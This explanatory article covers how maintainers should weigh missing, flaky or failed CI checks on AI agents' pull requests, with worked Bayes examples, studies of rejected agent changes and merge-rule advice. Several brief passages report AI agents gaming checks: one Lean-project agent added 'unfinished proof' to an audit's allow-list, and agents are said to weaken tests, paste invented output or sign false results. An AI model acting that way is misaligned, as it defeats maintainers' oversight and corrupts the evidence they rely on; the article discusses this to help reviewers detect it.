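One in seven failures in this project therefore pointed to a real problem. Server faults spoiled only about 1% of the runs, but real problems were rarer still, because the agents and reviewers had usually found them before the audits ran. If tests caught a real fault in one change out of five, the same servers would produce about one false alarm for every 20 real failures. The 42 to 7 split therefore shouldn't be applied to other projects. It also covers only the latest attempt of each run, so it leaves out server faults that disappeared on a retry.

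On GitHub, the reviewer usually needs the log to tell a test failure from a setup error. Travis CI, which many open-source projects used before GitHub Actions, labelled a build "failed" if the tests failed and "errored" if something broke during setup. Of the 3.3 million builds in *Empirical Study of Restarted and Flaky Builds on Travis CI* (2020), 18% failed and 11% errored, so nearly four in ten of these unsuccessful builds stopped before the tests produced a result. The change can still cause a setup error, for instance if the agent added a library that doesn't exist.

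Some results change when someone reruns the same commit, and developers call these results flaky. Ge and Zhang (2026), in *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions*, studied 1,960 open-source Java projects and found that developers had rerun 3.2% of builds. About 68% of the rerun builds were flaky. The most common causes were unreliable tests, network problems and trouble fetching the libraries a program depends on.

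The 68% figure doesn't apply to ordinary failures, because developers mostly rerun builds whose results they already suspect. Known flaky builds make up about 2% of all builds, and the true share is probably higher because nobody reran the rest. A flaky test can also reveal a real but intermittent defect, such as the date parser failing when two parts of the program change the same setting at once.

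When a failed check later passes, the reviewer should find out what changed in between. In the Lean project, an audit once failed because a theorem depended on an unfinished proof. An agent responded by adding "unfinished proof" to the list of things the audit allowed. Another audit caught the edit 14 minutes later, and the team restored the list and completed the proof before merging. Lu and colleagues recorded no other case of an agent loosening this audit. For the date parser, the maintainer could compare the failing and passing commits to check that the agent had edited the parser and not the tests or the workflow.

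### Recording "indeterminate" and counting the retries

A person who suspects that a server fault made a check fail can read the log and rerun the check, but an automatic system that records only "passed" or "failed" may reject a sound change or send an agent to repair code that isn't broken. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, therefore argues for a third status, "indeterminate", for any check that can't be shown to have run on the intended version of the code.

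Jarmak separates the question of whether a check ran properly on the right version from the question of whether it can tell good code from bad. A single red or green mark combines the two. When tests time out on an overloaded server or run on an outdated copy of the project, the check has not run properly on the right version, so its result is not evidence about the code. The right response is to repeat the check and leave the change as it is.

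Under this proposal, each attempt gets its own entry with the code version, the check version, the environment, the times, the status and a link to the raw output. Jarmak also describes a similar scheme at the web company Vercel, which sorts its agents' runs into "success", "flawed", "blocked" and "manual" and ships only the successes.

The proposal rests mainly on engineering reasoning. Jarmak cites only one study for it, by Ge and Zhang, which shows that CI results are unreliable but not that a third status leads to better decisions. A project that adopts the idea on GitHub also has to choose its label carefully, because "neutral", a natural label for an undecided check, wouldn't block the merge.

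Without separate entries, a system could also repeat a check until it passes and keep only the last result, and some of the changes it accepts would then have passed by luck. Jarmak compares this practice to drawing several samples and keeping the best one. On this view, retries are legitimate when the record shows that the code and the check stayed the same and only the environment differed. The record should also show how many attempts were made, because a check that often takes three should be repaired.

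### How each result changes the chance of a defect

Bayes' rule shows how far a result should move a reviewer's opinion. If D is a defective change, S a sound one and R the result that the reviewer sees, then

P(D given R) = P(D) × P(R given D) ÷ [P(D) × P(R given D) + P(S) × P(R given S)]

In words, it is the number of defective changes with that result, divided by the number of all changes with that result.

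In this invented example, 20% of the agent changes in a project are defective, and the check fails on 60% of defective changes and 10% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 changes, 200 are defective, and the check fails on 120 of them. It also fails on 80 of the 800 sound changes. Of the 200 changes that fail, 120 are defective, so a failed change has a 60% chance of being defective.

The table applies the rule to this result and four others. The first two rows are for projects where every change gets a run, and the last three are for projects where runs are missing, each for a different reason.

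| Result | How often if defective | How often if sound | Bayes' rule | Chance of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 60% | 10% | 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.08) | 60% |
| Passed | 40% | 90% | 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.72) | 10% |
| Absent, unrelated to quality | 20% | 20% | 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.16) | 20% |
| Absent, more often for defective changes | 30% | 15% | 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.12) | 33% |
| Absent, more often for sound changes | 10% | 25% | 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.20) | 9% |

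Depending on its cause, an absent result can leave the chance of a defect unchanged, raise it by two thirds or cut it by more than half. Only the ratio between the second and third columns matters, so a server outage that affects sound and defective changes equally leaves that chance unchanged, whether it removes 5% of all runs or 50%.

The 33% might fit a project where developers skip the run when they are in a hurry or expect it to fail, and the 9% might fit one where a filter skips text edits. In the second project, a missing run is a slightly better sign than a pass because text edits rarely break anything.

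The 9% doesn't apply to the date-parser fix, even in a project with such a filter. The fix changes 84 lines of code, so the filter wouldn't have skipped it, and the run must be missing for some other reason. Once a reviewer knows something about the cause, the rates for that cause are the relevant ones.

Inconclusive results work the same way. A time-out leaves the chance of a defect at 20% if all changes are equally likely to time out. If defective changes time out twice as often as sound ones, because some contain endless loops, a time-out raises that chance to 33%.

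The rule also shows how much retries can weaken a pass as evidence. Suppose the defects are now timing errors that appear only on some runs. Each run fails 60% of the time on a defective change and 10% of the time on a sound one, independently of earlier runs. If a system allows up to three runs and stops at the first pass, 78% of the defective changes will pass (1 − 0.6³). The chance that a change with a recorded pass is defective is then 16%, compared with 10% if only one run is allowed.

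A change that failed twice and then passed is in a much worse position:

(0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.0288 ÷ 0.0360 = 80%

A reviewer who saw only the final passing result would put the chance at 10%. That would be correct if the logs showed that both failures came from a server outage that would have stopped any change. With the same three results, the chance could be 80% or 10%, depending on what caused the failures.

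### What it is worth to run the missing check

The chance of a defect doesn't settle what to do, because investigating a change also costs something. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a merged defect costs the project 100 and that a full investigation costs 15 and finds every defect. With a 20% chance of a defect, the average cost per change is:

- Merging without looking: 0.2 × 100 = 20.
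- Investigating every change: 15.
- Running the check first, investigating the failures and merging the rest: 11, plus the cost of the check.

The 11 is the sum of 3 for investigating the 20% of changes that fail the check (0.2 × 15) and 8 for the defective changes that pass, which are 8% of all changes (0.08 × 100).

Running the check first is therefore the best choice if it costs less than 4. It almost certainly does for a small library whose tests take a few seconds, but it may not if the tests need hours on expensive machines.

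An investigation pays off whenever the chance of a defect is above 15%, since 0.15 × 100 = 15. The results for the three kinds of absence differ accordingly, assuming that the check works equally well in all of them:

| Why the run is absent | Chance of a defect | Merge without looking | Investigate | Run the check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to quality | 20% | 20 | 15 | 11 + check |
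| More common for defective changes | 33% | 33 | 15 | 17 + check |
| More common for sound changes | 9% | 9 | 15 | 6 + check |

In the second row, running the check doesn't help the reviewer decide whether to investigate. A pass would lower the chance of a defect from 33% to 18%, which is still above the 15% threshold, so the reviewer would have to investigate anyway. The check may still help to locate the fault. A check is worth running only if at least one of its possible results would change what the reviewer does.

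The example is sensitive to its assumptions. If a merged defect costs 1,000, as it might in software that handles payments, investigation is worthwhile when the probability of a defect is above 1.5%, and even a change that has passed the check needs investigation. Investigation may also miss defects. The engineers at Meta who judged faulty agent patches by reading them missed most of the faults. If investigation finds only half of the defects, investigating everything costs 15 + 10 = 25, which is more than merging without looking. Running the check first then costs 17 plus the cost of the check, so it is still the cheapest choice if the check costs less than 3.

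A maintainer can use this reasoning without exact figures. For the date parser, the tests take little effort to run, nothing about the missing run is reassuring, and a wrong date could seriously damage someone's data, so the maintainer should run the tests and add the case from the complaint.

### Why projects reject agents' changes

The example sorts changes into sound and defective ones, but GitHub records only whether a project merged them. Three studies in which researchers read samples of rejected changes from AIDev show why rejected changes can't all be treated as defective.

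*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) covers changes of all kinds. *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) and *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) cover only fixes. The table groups the last two studies' detailed reasons why fixes were not merged under broader headings.

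| | Peralta and colleagues | Alam and colleagues | Abujadallah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected changes examined | 353 | 326 | 306, none by Codex |
| Problem with the change, or a failed check | 35.7% | 38.7% | 17.3% |
| Other reasons | 31.2% | 57.4% | 33.3% |
| No visible reason | 33.1% | 4.0% | 49.3% |

No study found a visible technical fault in most of the rejected changes. The other reasons for rejection were often unrelated to the code. In Alam and colleagues' sample, the most common reason was that another pull request had already solved the problem (22.1%). Abujadallah and colleagues found that 17.3% had been closed after a long period without activity. In another 7.5%, the agent had broken down, sometimes before writing any code. One developer gave up on a pull request because the agent, Devin, was "currently unreachable".

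The studies disagree most about the share of rejections with no visible reason, which ranges from 4% to 49%. They used the same dataset, so much of the difference probably comes from how readily the researchers inferred a reason from thin evidence. Abujadallah and colleagues' two raters disagreed on 93 of the 306 cases. Peralta and colleagues classed a change as "unknown" if its comments, CI results and closing gave no reliable clue to why it was rejected, and they warn against counting such cases as agent failures. The same caution applies to a missing check run.

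Failed tests account for a minority of rejections. Alam and colleagues attribute 18.1% of rejections to them, close to the share that Ehsani and colleagues attributed to failed builds or tests. Abujadallah and colleagues found CI failures in only 6.9%, and some of those came from infrastructure problems. The choice of agents explains most of this gap. Alam and colleagues' breakdown by agent doesn't add up in every column, but it assigns 50 of the 59 test failures to Codex, which Abujadallah and colleagues left out. Without Codex, failed tests and builds would make up about 5% of Alam and colleagues' sample.

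A maintainer using Bayes' rule should therefore not take the project's rejection rate as the starting estimate of the share of changes that are defective. In Alam and colleagues' data, projects closed 26% of agents' fixes without merging them. If about 39% of those had a technical problem, that is roughly 10% of all the fixes. The 10% leaves out defective changes that the projects merged, so it isn't the share of defective changes either.

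### How often merged changes need a fix

Defects in merged changes become visible only when someone notices and fixes them. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed 4,505 merged agent changes from 2025 for 30 days each, in repositories with at least 500 stars. For 22.9% of the changes, they found at least one later fix that touched one of the same files. They then used an AI model, tested against human labels, to judge whether the later fix repaired something the earlier change had introduced. Only 4.5% of the merged changes had a verified fix of this kind.

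The drop from 22.9% to 4.5% is a reason to treat simpler counts with caution. In a busy project, developers often edit the same file for unrelated reasons, so a later fix nearby doesn't show that the first change was faulty.

The 4.5% is closer to a minimum than to a full count of defects. It leaves out repairs made after 30 days, repairs in other files, and defects nobody has found. These changes had also been through whatever tests and review the projects used, so the figure should be compared with the invented example's 10% chance of a defect after a pass, not its 20% chance before any check.

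Over the same period, 3.7% of agent changes had a verified fix, compared with 2.3% of human changes. Within the same repositories, the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agent changes as for human ones (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). The agent that wrote the faulty change opened about 70% of the fixes.

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found a different result in 2,275 merged agent changes and as many human ones from Python projects. They searched for later commits with words such as "fix" or "crash" in the message and traced the repaired lines back to the change that introduced them. Agent changes were slightly less likely than human ones to have introduced a bug, but the difference was negligible and mostly within the range of chance. Keyword searches pick up many commits that don't repair a bug, which could obscure a real difference. This can't fully explain why the two studies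 disagree, because Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found more fixes after agent changes even before verifying the fixes. The studies also covered different projects and a different mix of agents.

*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked agent and human contributions in 182 repositories. Both needed about the same amount of later maintenance overall, but agents' code needed more corrections and introduced more security weaknesses. The evidence suggests that agents' merged changes need somewhat more repair than people's, but the difference isn't large or consistent enough to justify distrusting a particular change.

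### Whether absent checks predict later defects

None of these results shows whether changes merged without a check run cause more trouble later. No published study seems to have examined this.

The nearest finding is about review. Xia and Miller report that maintenance of agents' code is about 6% higher for each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of a project's changes merged without review. If that held across the range, a project that merged 60% of its changes without review would have roughly a third more of this maintenance than one that merged 10% without review. But projects that skip review may also have weaker tests, less experienced developers or a more experimental product, so the missing reviews may not be the cause.

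*Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) recommends running the full CI before merging an agent's bug fix. It used an automatic tool to check merged fixes for quality problems, such as duplicated text and overly complex code, and found that agents whose fixes were merged quickly and often didn't consistently leave better code. That is a good reason not to treat a merge as proof of quality, but the study didn't compare changes with a CI run to changes without one.

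Takerngsaksiri and colleagues were almost able to make the comparison. They tested whether four things visible at merge (time in review, number of commits, amount of rewriting and number of review comments) were associated with later fixes, but they did not include check results.

Their findings also show that such a comparison could easily mislead. Across all repositories, changes that later needed a fix had received slightly fewer review comments than the rest. But within the same repository, after adjustment for the number of files, changes with more comments were more likely to need a fix, presumably because difficult changes attract more discussion. A study of missing check runs would also have to compare changes within repositories, and to separate the causes of absence, because documentation edits that skipped the checks could otherwise hide the effect of leaving code untested.

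Counting later fixes may also understate the defects in a project that rarely runs its tests, because the project will find fewer of them. Researchers could avoid this by running the missing checks themselves on code changes that projects merged without a run. They would run each project's tests on the head revision and compare the failure rate with that of similar changes whose checks ran before the merge. Some old versions would no longer build, and the tests would miss some defects, but the result wouldn't depend on whether anyone had noticed a fault. A maintainer could do the same with the last 20 or 30 unchecked merges to get a rough idea of what an absent result means in that project.

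## Asking for evidence and setting merge rules

In the cost example, running the missing check first was usually the cheapest choice. But a reviewer can't always run the check, and even if it passes, it may not answer the important question. The steps below start with the cheapest.

### When there is no evidence

1. Find the cause. If the change is certain to get a run before it reaches users, the reviewer can simply wait for it.

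2. Start the run if that is cheap. The reviewer can approve a waiting workflow, ask the author to resolve a conflict, or check out the head revision and run the tests by hand. Running a stranger's tests means running a stranger's code, so this should happen in a disposable environment that holds no passwords or keys.

3. Ask for one specific check that someone else can repeat. "Please test this more" invites another "all tests pass". The best check to ask for is one whose result could change the decision. Both engineers at Bashi AI told Manji that their reviews had mattered when they tested a change against something outside the diff, such as real data or boundary values.

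4. Narrow or split the change. If the date-parser fix also rewrites how the library reads month names, the agent can move that part to a separate pull request. The maintainer can then merge the leap-year fix once there is evidence for it.

5. Hold the change, with a date for the next look, and close it if nobody can answer by then. The closing comment should give the lack of an answer as the reason, so that nobody later counts the change as a faulty one.

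Suppose the date-parser maintainer has run the 41 existing tests on the head revision. They pass, but none of them includes 29 February. The maintainer could send this request:

> The 41 existing tests pass on commit 3f9c2ab on my machine, but none of them parses 29 February. Please add three tests to `tests/test_parser.py` to check that 29 Feb 2028 gives exactly that date and that 29 Feb 2027 and 29 Feb 2100 each give an error. Then please run `pytest tests/test_parser.py` on your new commit, and again on the old parser with the new test file. I expect 44 passes on the new commit, and 43 passes and one failure (29 Feb 2028) on the old parser. Please post the full output of both runs, with the commit, Python version, time zone and language setting. If you can't run something, please tell me what and why. I'll repeat the run on the new commit before I merge.

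Stating the expected result makes an unexpected one easy to notice. If the 2028 test passes on the old parser, for example, the user's complaint must have another cause, perhaps a different date format. The last sentence of the request gives the author a reason not to paste invented or outdated output.

### When a check has failed

When a check fails, the reviewer should start with its log. The first error is usually the most useful, because later ones often follow from it.

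Next, the reviewer should look at the target branch. If the same check fails there, as it did for the four merges that Bashi AI's script wrongly logged as green, the failure may be unrelated to the change. Someone should repair the target branch and then rerun the check.

Otherwise, the reviewer has to work out whether the code or the server is at fault. A message showing that the parser accepted 29 February 2100, a date that doesn't exist, points to the code. A refused download points to the server, unless the change added that download.

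After a server fault, the reviewer can repeat the check on the same commit and should keep a record of both attempts. OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, applies a strict version of this rule to the audit that checks its dependencies for known security flaws. Its CI retries the audit after time-outs and server errors, waiting longer each time, and logs the attempts. If the audit service stays unavailable, the CI blocks the change because, according to the project's documentation, an unavailable audit is "incomplete coverage, not a clean result."

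After a code fault, the change goes back to its author. Jarmak recommends treating the repaired code as a new version with its own result and leaving the failure attached to the old one. Suppose the date-parser agent adds the three requested tests in commit 5b2d9fa. The record might then look like this:

| Attempt | Commit | Result | What the log shows | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5b2d9fa | Failure | The server could not download a library | Rerun |
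| 2 | 5b2d9fa | Failure | The parser accepted 29 Feb 2100 | Return to the author |
| 3 | 8d41e07 | Success | 44 tests passed | Compare the two commits |

The last step is necessary because an agent can also make a test pass by weakening it. Some agents now repair failing checks without being asked. One of them, PR Steward in Anthropic's Claude Ship, comments after each push on what it changed and how to undo it, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026). Reviewers can use the comment to find the edit, but they still have to read the edit itself.

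If a rerun passes on unchanged code and the log shows no server fault, the test is probably unreliable. Mergify, which sells merge queues, points out that rerunning gets one pull request merged but discards what the failure revealed about the tests. The reviewer should open an issue for the test and attach the logs from both runs.

Reviewers should not merge a failed change on a promise to fix it later. At Bashi AI, the two changes approved "with one precondition" were both merged without the fix. A reviewer with a condition should use GitHub's "request changes" option, which can block the merge. If an urgent security fix can't wait, someone with authority should record the exception, the reason and a deadline before merging.

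### Rules for a whole project

Written instructions are a weak way to enforce any of this. Of 45 standing corrections that Manji's team wrote for its agents in the autumn of 2026, only three were fully enforced by a technical mechanism, and 35 existed only as text. Jarmak similarly argues that a review is only advice if it can record a rejection but can't stop the merge. A project can test its merge gate by opening a pull request with a deliberately failing test and checking that nobody, including administrators, can merge it.

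**Requiring a named check to pass on the head revision** is the most useful single rule. GitHub also lets a project choose which app must report the check, so that another account can't supply a passing result under the same name. The check uses server time and delays merges, and one unreliable test can hold up everyone. If someone renames the job, GitHub keeps waiting for a check under the old name, which will never report.

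The main and release branches need protection. If the team wants to rely on evidence from the intermediate merges in a stack of pull requests, the branches that receive those merges need it too. GitHub's rulesets can cover all branches whose names match a pattern. Protecting more branches requires more check runs and approvals, so a team may reasonably decide to protect only the branch that receives the combined change. It should then ignore approvals given lower in the stack. Manji also recommends logging every change to the protection settings, including who or which agent made it and why.

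**Tests on the merged result.** Two changes can each pass tests alone but fail together, for example if one renames a function that the other calls. A project can prevent this by requiring each branch to be up to date before it merges, but every merge then leaves the other waiting branches out of date. If ten changes are waiting and their authors update every remaining branch after each merge, the project needs 55 test runs (10 + 9 + 8 and so on) instead of ten.

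A merge queue avoids much of this work by testing each change together with the ones ahead of it. Bernstein's *Merge-gate stack*, an open-source project's account of its own merge rules, reports that without a queue, six pull requests open at once cancelled each other's CI runs, so the passing results belonged to revisions that nobody merged. After one bad merge broke the main branch, the automatic process kept adding changes on top of it. But a queue is a single point of failure. mabl (2026), a testing software company, reports losing a day at a time to faults in its merge queue.

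**A description template.** Four questions are enough:

```
What should behave differently after this change?
Which command did you run, and what was its full output?
On which commit, and in which environment?
What did you not test, and why?
```

Willison (2026) quotes a similar list that Armin Ronacher, an open-source maintainer, wrote for bug reports. Its last item is the exact error or log. Authors need a few minutes to fill in a template, and reviewers need some time to read it. An automatic check can confirm that the fields aren't empty, but not that the answers are true.

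**Separate identities for agents.** If each agent has its own account, the record shows which approvals came from people. Separate accounts alone aren't enough, because the GitHub permission that lets an agent open pull requests also lets it submit reviews. Manji proposes a code-owners file, which lists who must approve changes to which files. If the file lists only people, an agent can still comment, but its approval doesn't satisfy the rule. Agents also shouldn't hold credentials that can change the protection settings.

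Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes an agent that has its own service account and responds first to CI failures. Its standing instructions are in a repository, where colleagues can review changes to them. Setting up such accounts takes time, and the people on the code-owners list can become a bottleneck. Three days after the study ended, Manji's team had not yet made the change.

**Lighter rules for low-risk changes.** With Claude Ship, a team can write a policy file that lets Claude approve routine changes and sends others to a person. Anthropic advises most customers to run the approval agent in observe-only mode first, so they can compare its decisions with their own. On Anthropic's Claude Code team, which uses automated reviews as part of a broader process, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled from June to September 2026, and the share later reverted fell by more than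 40%. If merges had exactly doubled and the reverted share had fallen by 40%, the total number of reverted changes would still have risen by about 20%. The figures also don't separate the effect of the reviews from the effects of better models or other changes over the summer.

The main risk is mislabelling a dangerous change as "routine". A project should therefore define low risk by the files and behaviour a change affects, not by the author's description. It should also require a person to approve edits to tests, CI configuration and the policy file.

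For the date-parser library, the short template and a required check on the main branch that also applies to administrators would cover most needs. A merge queue would be worth considering only if changes often waited for each other.

### What open-source projects require

Some open-source projects now have policies for AI-assisted contributions, and several of them concentrate on who is responsible, not on which tests ran.

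LLVM, a collection of tools for building compilers, lets contributors use any tool as long as there is a "human in the loop", meaning that they must read and review all AI-generated code and text before asking anyone else to review it. The contributor counts as the author, is fully accountable and should be able to answer questions about the work. LLVM also forbids automated review tools that publish comments without human review. Contributors may not use AI to fix issues labelled "good first issue", because the project keeps these as learning opportunities for newcomers.

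An earlier draft of the policy, on which Bradbury (2025) commented in *Strengthen our quality standards and connect AI contribution policy to it*, made contributors responsible for reviewing, testing and understanding everything they submitted. The main rule of the final policy covers reading and reviewing but does not mention tests. According to It's FOSS's *Open Source Project LLVM Says Yes to AI-Generated Code*, the first draft also limited newcomers to 150 lines of non-test code. Excluding tests from that count was sensible, since contributors could otherwise have met the limit by dropping them.

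LLVM's first draft borrowed heavily from the policy of Fedora, a Linux distribution, which also treats the contributor as the author and holds them accountable for the whole contribution. QEMU, a program that emulates computers, chose a much stricter policy, as Kant (2025) pointed out in the LLVM discussion. In 2025 it declined any contribution known or suspected to contain AI-generated content, mainly because of doubts about licensing, though contributors could ask for an exception. Test evidence alone would not make an agent's patch acceptable under that policy. AutoGPT, by contrast, asks contributors in its pull request template whether they have made a test plan and followed it.

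| Project | Who is responsible | What it asks about testing | The date-parser fix under these rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLVM | A person who has read everything and can answer questions | Nothing explicit in the main rule | Acceptable once a person has read all 84 lines and answers for them |
| Fedora | The contributor | Left to the project's normal standards | Acceptable if it meets those standards |
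| QEMU (2025) | The contributor, who must also certify the right to submit the code | Tests can't make AI-generated code acceptable | Declined |
| AutoGPT | The contributor | A test plan, and confirmation that someone followed it | Incomplete until someone makes and follows a plan |

LLVM emphasizes responsibility because its maintainers saw more low-quality AI-assisted contributions during 2025, according to LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*, and wanted a person to vouch that each contribution was worth the time needed to review it. Some LLVM contributors found the policy too permissive, DevClass reported, and one wanted to ban AI contributions altogether. Having a responsible person helps when evidence is absent, because reviewers have someone to ask. But that person's claim to have read the code is itself unverified, and even a careful reader can miss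 a fault, so a project that adopts a policy like LLVM's still needs a required check.

### Testing after the merge

Some organisations merge so many changes that they can't finish testing each one before merging it. Anthropic (2026) reports in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* that its daily merges rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. At 30,000 a day, spread evenly over 24 hours, about 625 other changes would merge during a 30-minute test run.

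A conventional merge queue, which locks the whole repository, doesn't work at Anthropic's rate of 30,000 merges a day, according to @IT's *1年以内に他社も「もうGitは限界」 1日3万マージに激増のAnthropicが明かす「AIエージェント規模」開発インフラ構築の裏側*. Anthropic therefore concentrates its automated testing between merge and deployment, and Claude repairs the resulting conflicts. *Anthropic remplace Git par son système interne Scion* gives the same reason, that hundreds or thousands of changes may merge while a test runs.

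The team behind Scion, Anthropic's new version control system, still reviews every change to it, but for intent rather than line by line, according to a quote in Second Thoughts' *Anthropic’s Scion*. Anthropic also describes automated security reviews before and after code reaches production.

Testing after the merge is a sound choice under four conditions:

- Merged code can't reach users until it passes. Otherwise the users do the testing.
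- The team can find the faulty change quickly. With 625 candidates and one culprit, repeatedly halving the list takes up to ten test runs, or five hours if each takes half an hour and they run one after another. Unreliable tests can send the search in the wrong direction.
- The team can undo a change easily. This is harder if it has already altered stored data or if hundreds of later changes depend on it.
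- A broken main branch doesn't stop everyone else's work.

The date-parser library's maintainers have no reason to work this way, since they merge a few changes a week and the tests take seconds. Some users may also install the library directly from its main branch, so a faulty change would reach them before any test had run.

When a company tests changes after merge instead of before, a pull request may have no test run on its head revision, and a reviewer can't conclude anything from that absence. The reviewer instead needs a record showing whether the exact revision that the company deployed had passed its tests before deployment began. Manji's procedure still works if the deployed revision replaces the head revision and the start of deployment replaces the merge time. The record should also list the changes added since the last revision that passed, so that someone can trace a failure.

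Monitoring after a release can add evidence but can't replace tests. In a training example from Anthropic, Claude releases each push to the main branch on a staging server, a private copy of the service. It waits five minutes, checks the server error rate and restores the previous version if the new one looks unhealthy. A parser that turned 29 February into 1 March would pass this check, because a wrong date doesn't cause a server error.

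More merges can also mean more failures, even if the quality of each change stays the same. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, roughly doubled its merges on peak weekdays, from about 30 to 74, as AI came to write most of its new code. Incidents grew roughly in line with the number of changes, and the company now aims to make each failure easy to contain. Testing capacity may not keep up either. On GitLab's hosting service, customers pushed code 50% more often than a year before but created only 40% more CI pipelines, or about 7% fewer per push, according to GitLab's *Scaling Git for the agentic software factory* (2026).

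### Signed test records

A company that uses the date-parser library may want proof of testing that doesn't depend on the maintainer's word or on GitHub's records, which GitHub deletes after 410 days. A signed test record can provide this proof. The CI service writes a statement about the test run and signs it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can detect later changes to the statement.

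The in-toto project, which develops formats for such statements, has one for test results. A simplified record for the date parser would contain:

```
Subject:        commit 8d41e07
Result:         PASSED
Configuration:  the workflow file, identified by its hash
Passed tests:   the names of the 44 tests
Signature:      the project's CI service
```

Before relying on the record, the company should check that the signature is valid, that it trusts the signer, that the commit is the one it will use, and that the configuration is the one it expects. A record that passes these checks is much better evidence than pasted output of who ran which tests on which revision.

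SLSA, a framework for protecting software from tampering, has source code requirements that cover how a revision reached a protected branch and which controls applied at the time. A record made at the time would have helped Manji, who had to reconstruct when the team had switched its rules off. At the strictest level, two trusted people must agree to each change. An approval that an agent submits through a person's account would only appear to meet this requirement.

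A signature on a test result doesn't show whether the test was worth running. The 41 original tests would get a valid signature even though they don't cover leap years. The signature also identifies only the key that was used, not who decided to sign. An agent that can use the key can sign a false result.

The in-toto format allows a result of passed, warned or failed, but has no value for a run that a server fault interrupted. A missing record is therefore ambiguous unless the project blocks any change without one. For a small library, managing the signing keys is probably more trouble than it is worth until someone downstream asks for the records.

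### Objections to compulsory evidence

Evidence rules can burden volunteers. Someone who fixes a small bug in an evening may give up if they have to fill in a form with two test runs and a list of settings. Maintainers can reduce this burden by automating most of the work. A required check records a test run without contributors having to write anything. The template then only needs to cover behaviour that the automatic tests don't, and contributors can skip it for documentation edits.

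Without the rules, someone still has to check the change. In its policy, quoted by DevClass, LLVM warns that AI use "shifts effort from the implementor to the reviewer", and reviewers are volunteers too. The author, or the author's agent, can usually run a command faster than a reviewer can work out which command is relevant.

Another objection is that people and agents will produce whatever satisfies the rule. A project that requires a test file may get tests that check nothing, and one that requires a test plan may get boilerplate. This is likely enough that a project shouldn't accept a change just because it has a test file or a test plan heading. For a bug fix, it can require a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new, which a test that doesn't check the result rarely does. Reviewers can also rerun a few of the reported commands each month. A template is harder to fill with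 boilerplate if authors must say what they did not test.

The third objection is that strict rules for agents may unfairly punish sound work because an agent wrote it, and may push developers to remove the marks that identify agents' work. The evidence on quality doesn't clearly support harsher treatment. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found more later fixes after agents' changes, while Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found no clear difference. Mergify's 2026 report on merge queues found that AI-assisted changes broke the main branch about half as often as others. But Mergify sells merge queues, and its report also found that main branches broke far more often in larger teams and in private code. If AI-assisted changes came more often from small teams or open-source projects, that could explain part of the gap.

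The better rule is to require the same evidence for changes of equal risk, whoever wrote them. Developers then gain little by hiding an agent's involvement, because the required tests are the same. For changes written by agents, it is also reasonable to require a named person who can answer questions, since a change written by a person already has one.

There is little data on whether compulsory evidence leads to better software. At Bashi AI, enforcing the rule produced the required records. Reviewers requested changes on 5.2% of pull requests after the team began working under the rule, up from 2.7% before. But the median time from opening a pull request to merging it rose from 1.0 to 21.7 hours. In the same weeks, the team changed its CI, began merging changes one at a time and worked through a backlog, so Manji doesn't attribute the delay to the rule.

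A project could test its template for verification evidence by using it on a randomly chosen half of its pull requests for three months. It could then compare the two halves by how many descriptions included a repeatable check, how long merges took, and how many changes later needed a fix. A small library would have too few fixes to compare, but it would soon find out whether the template produced useful answers or perfunctory ones.
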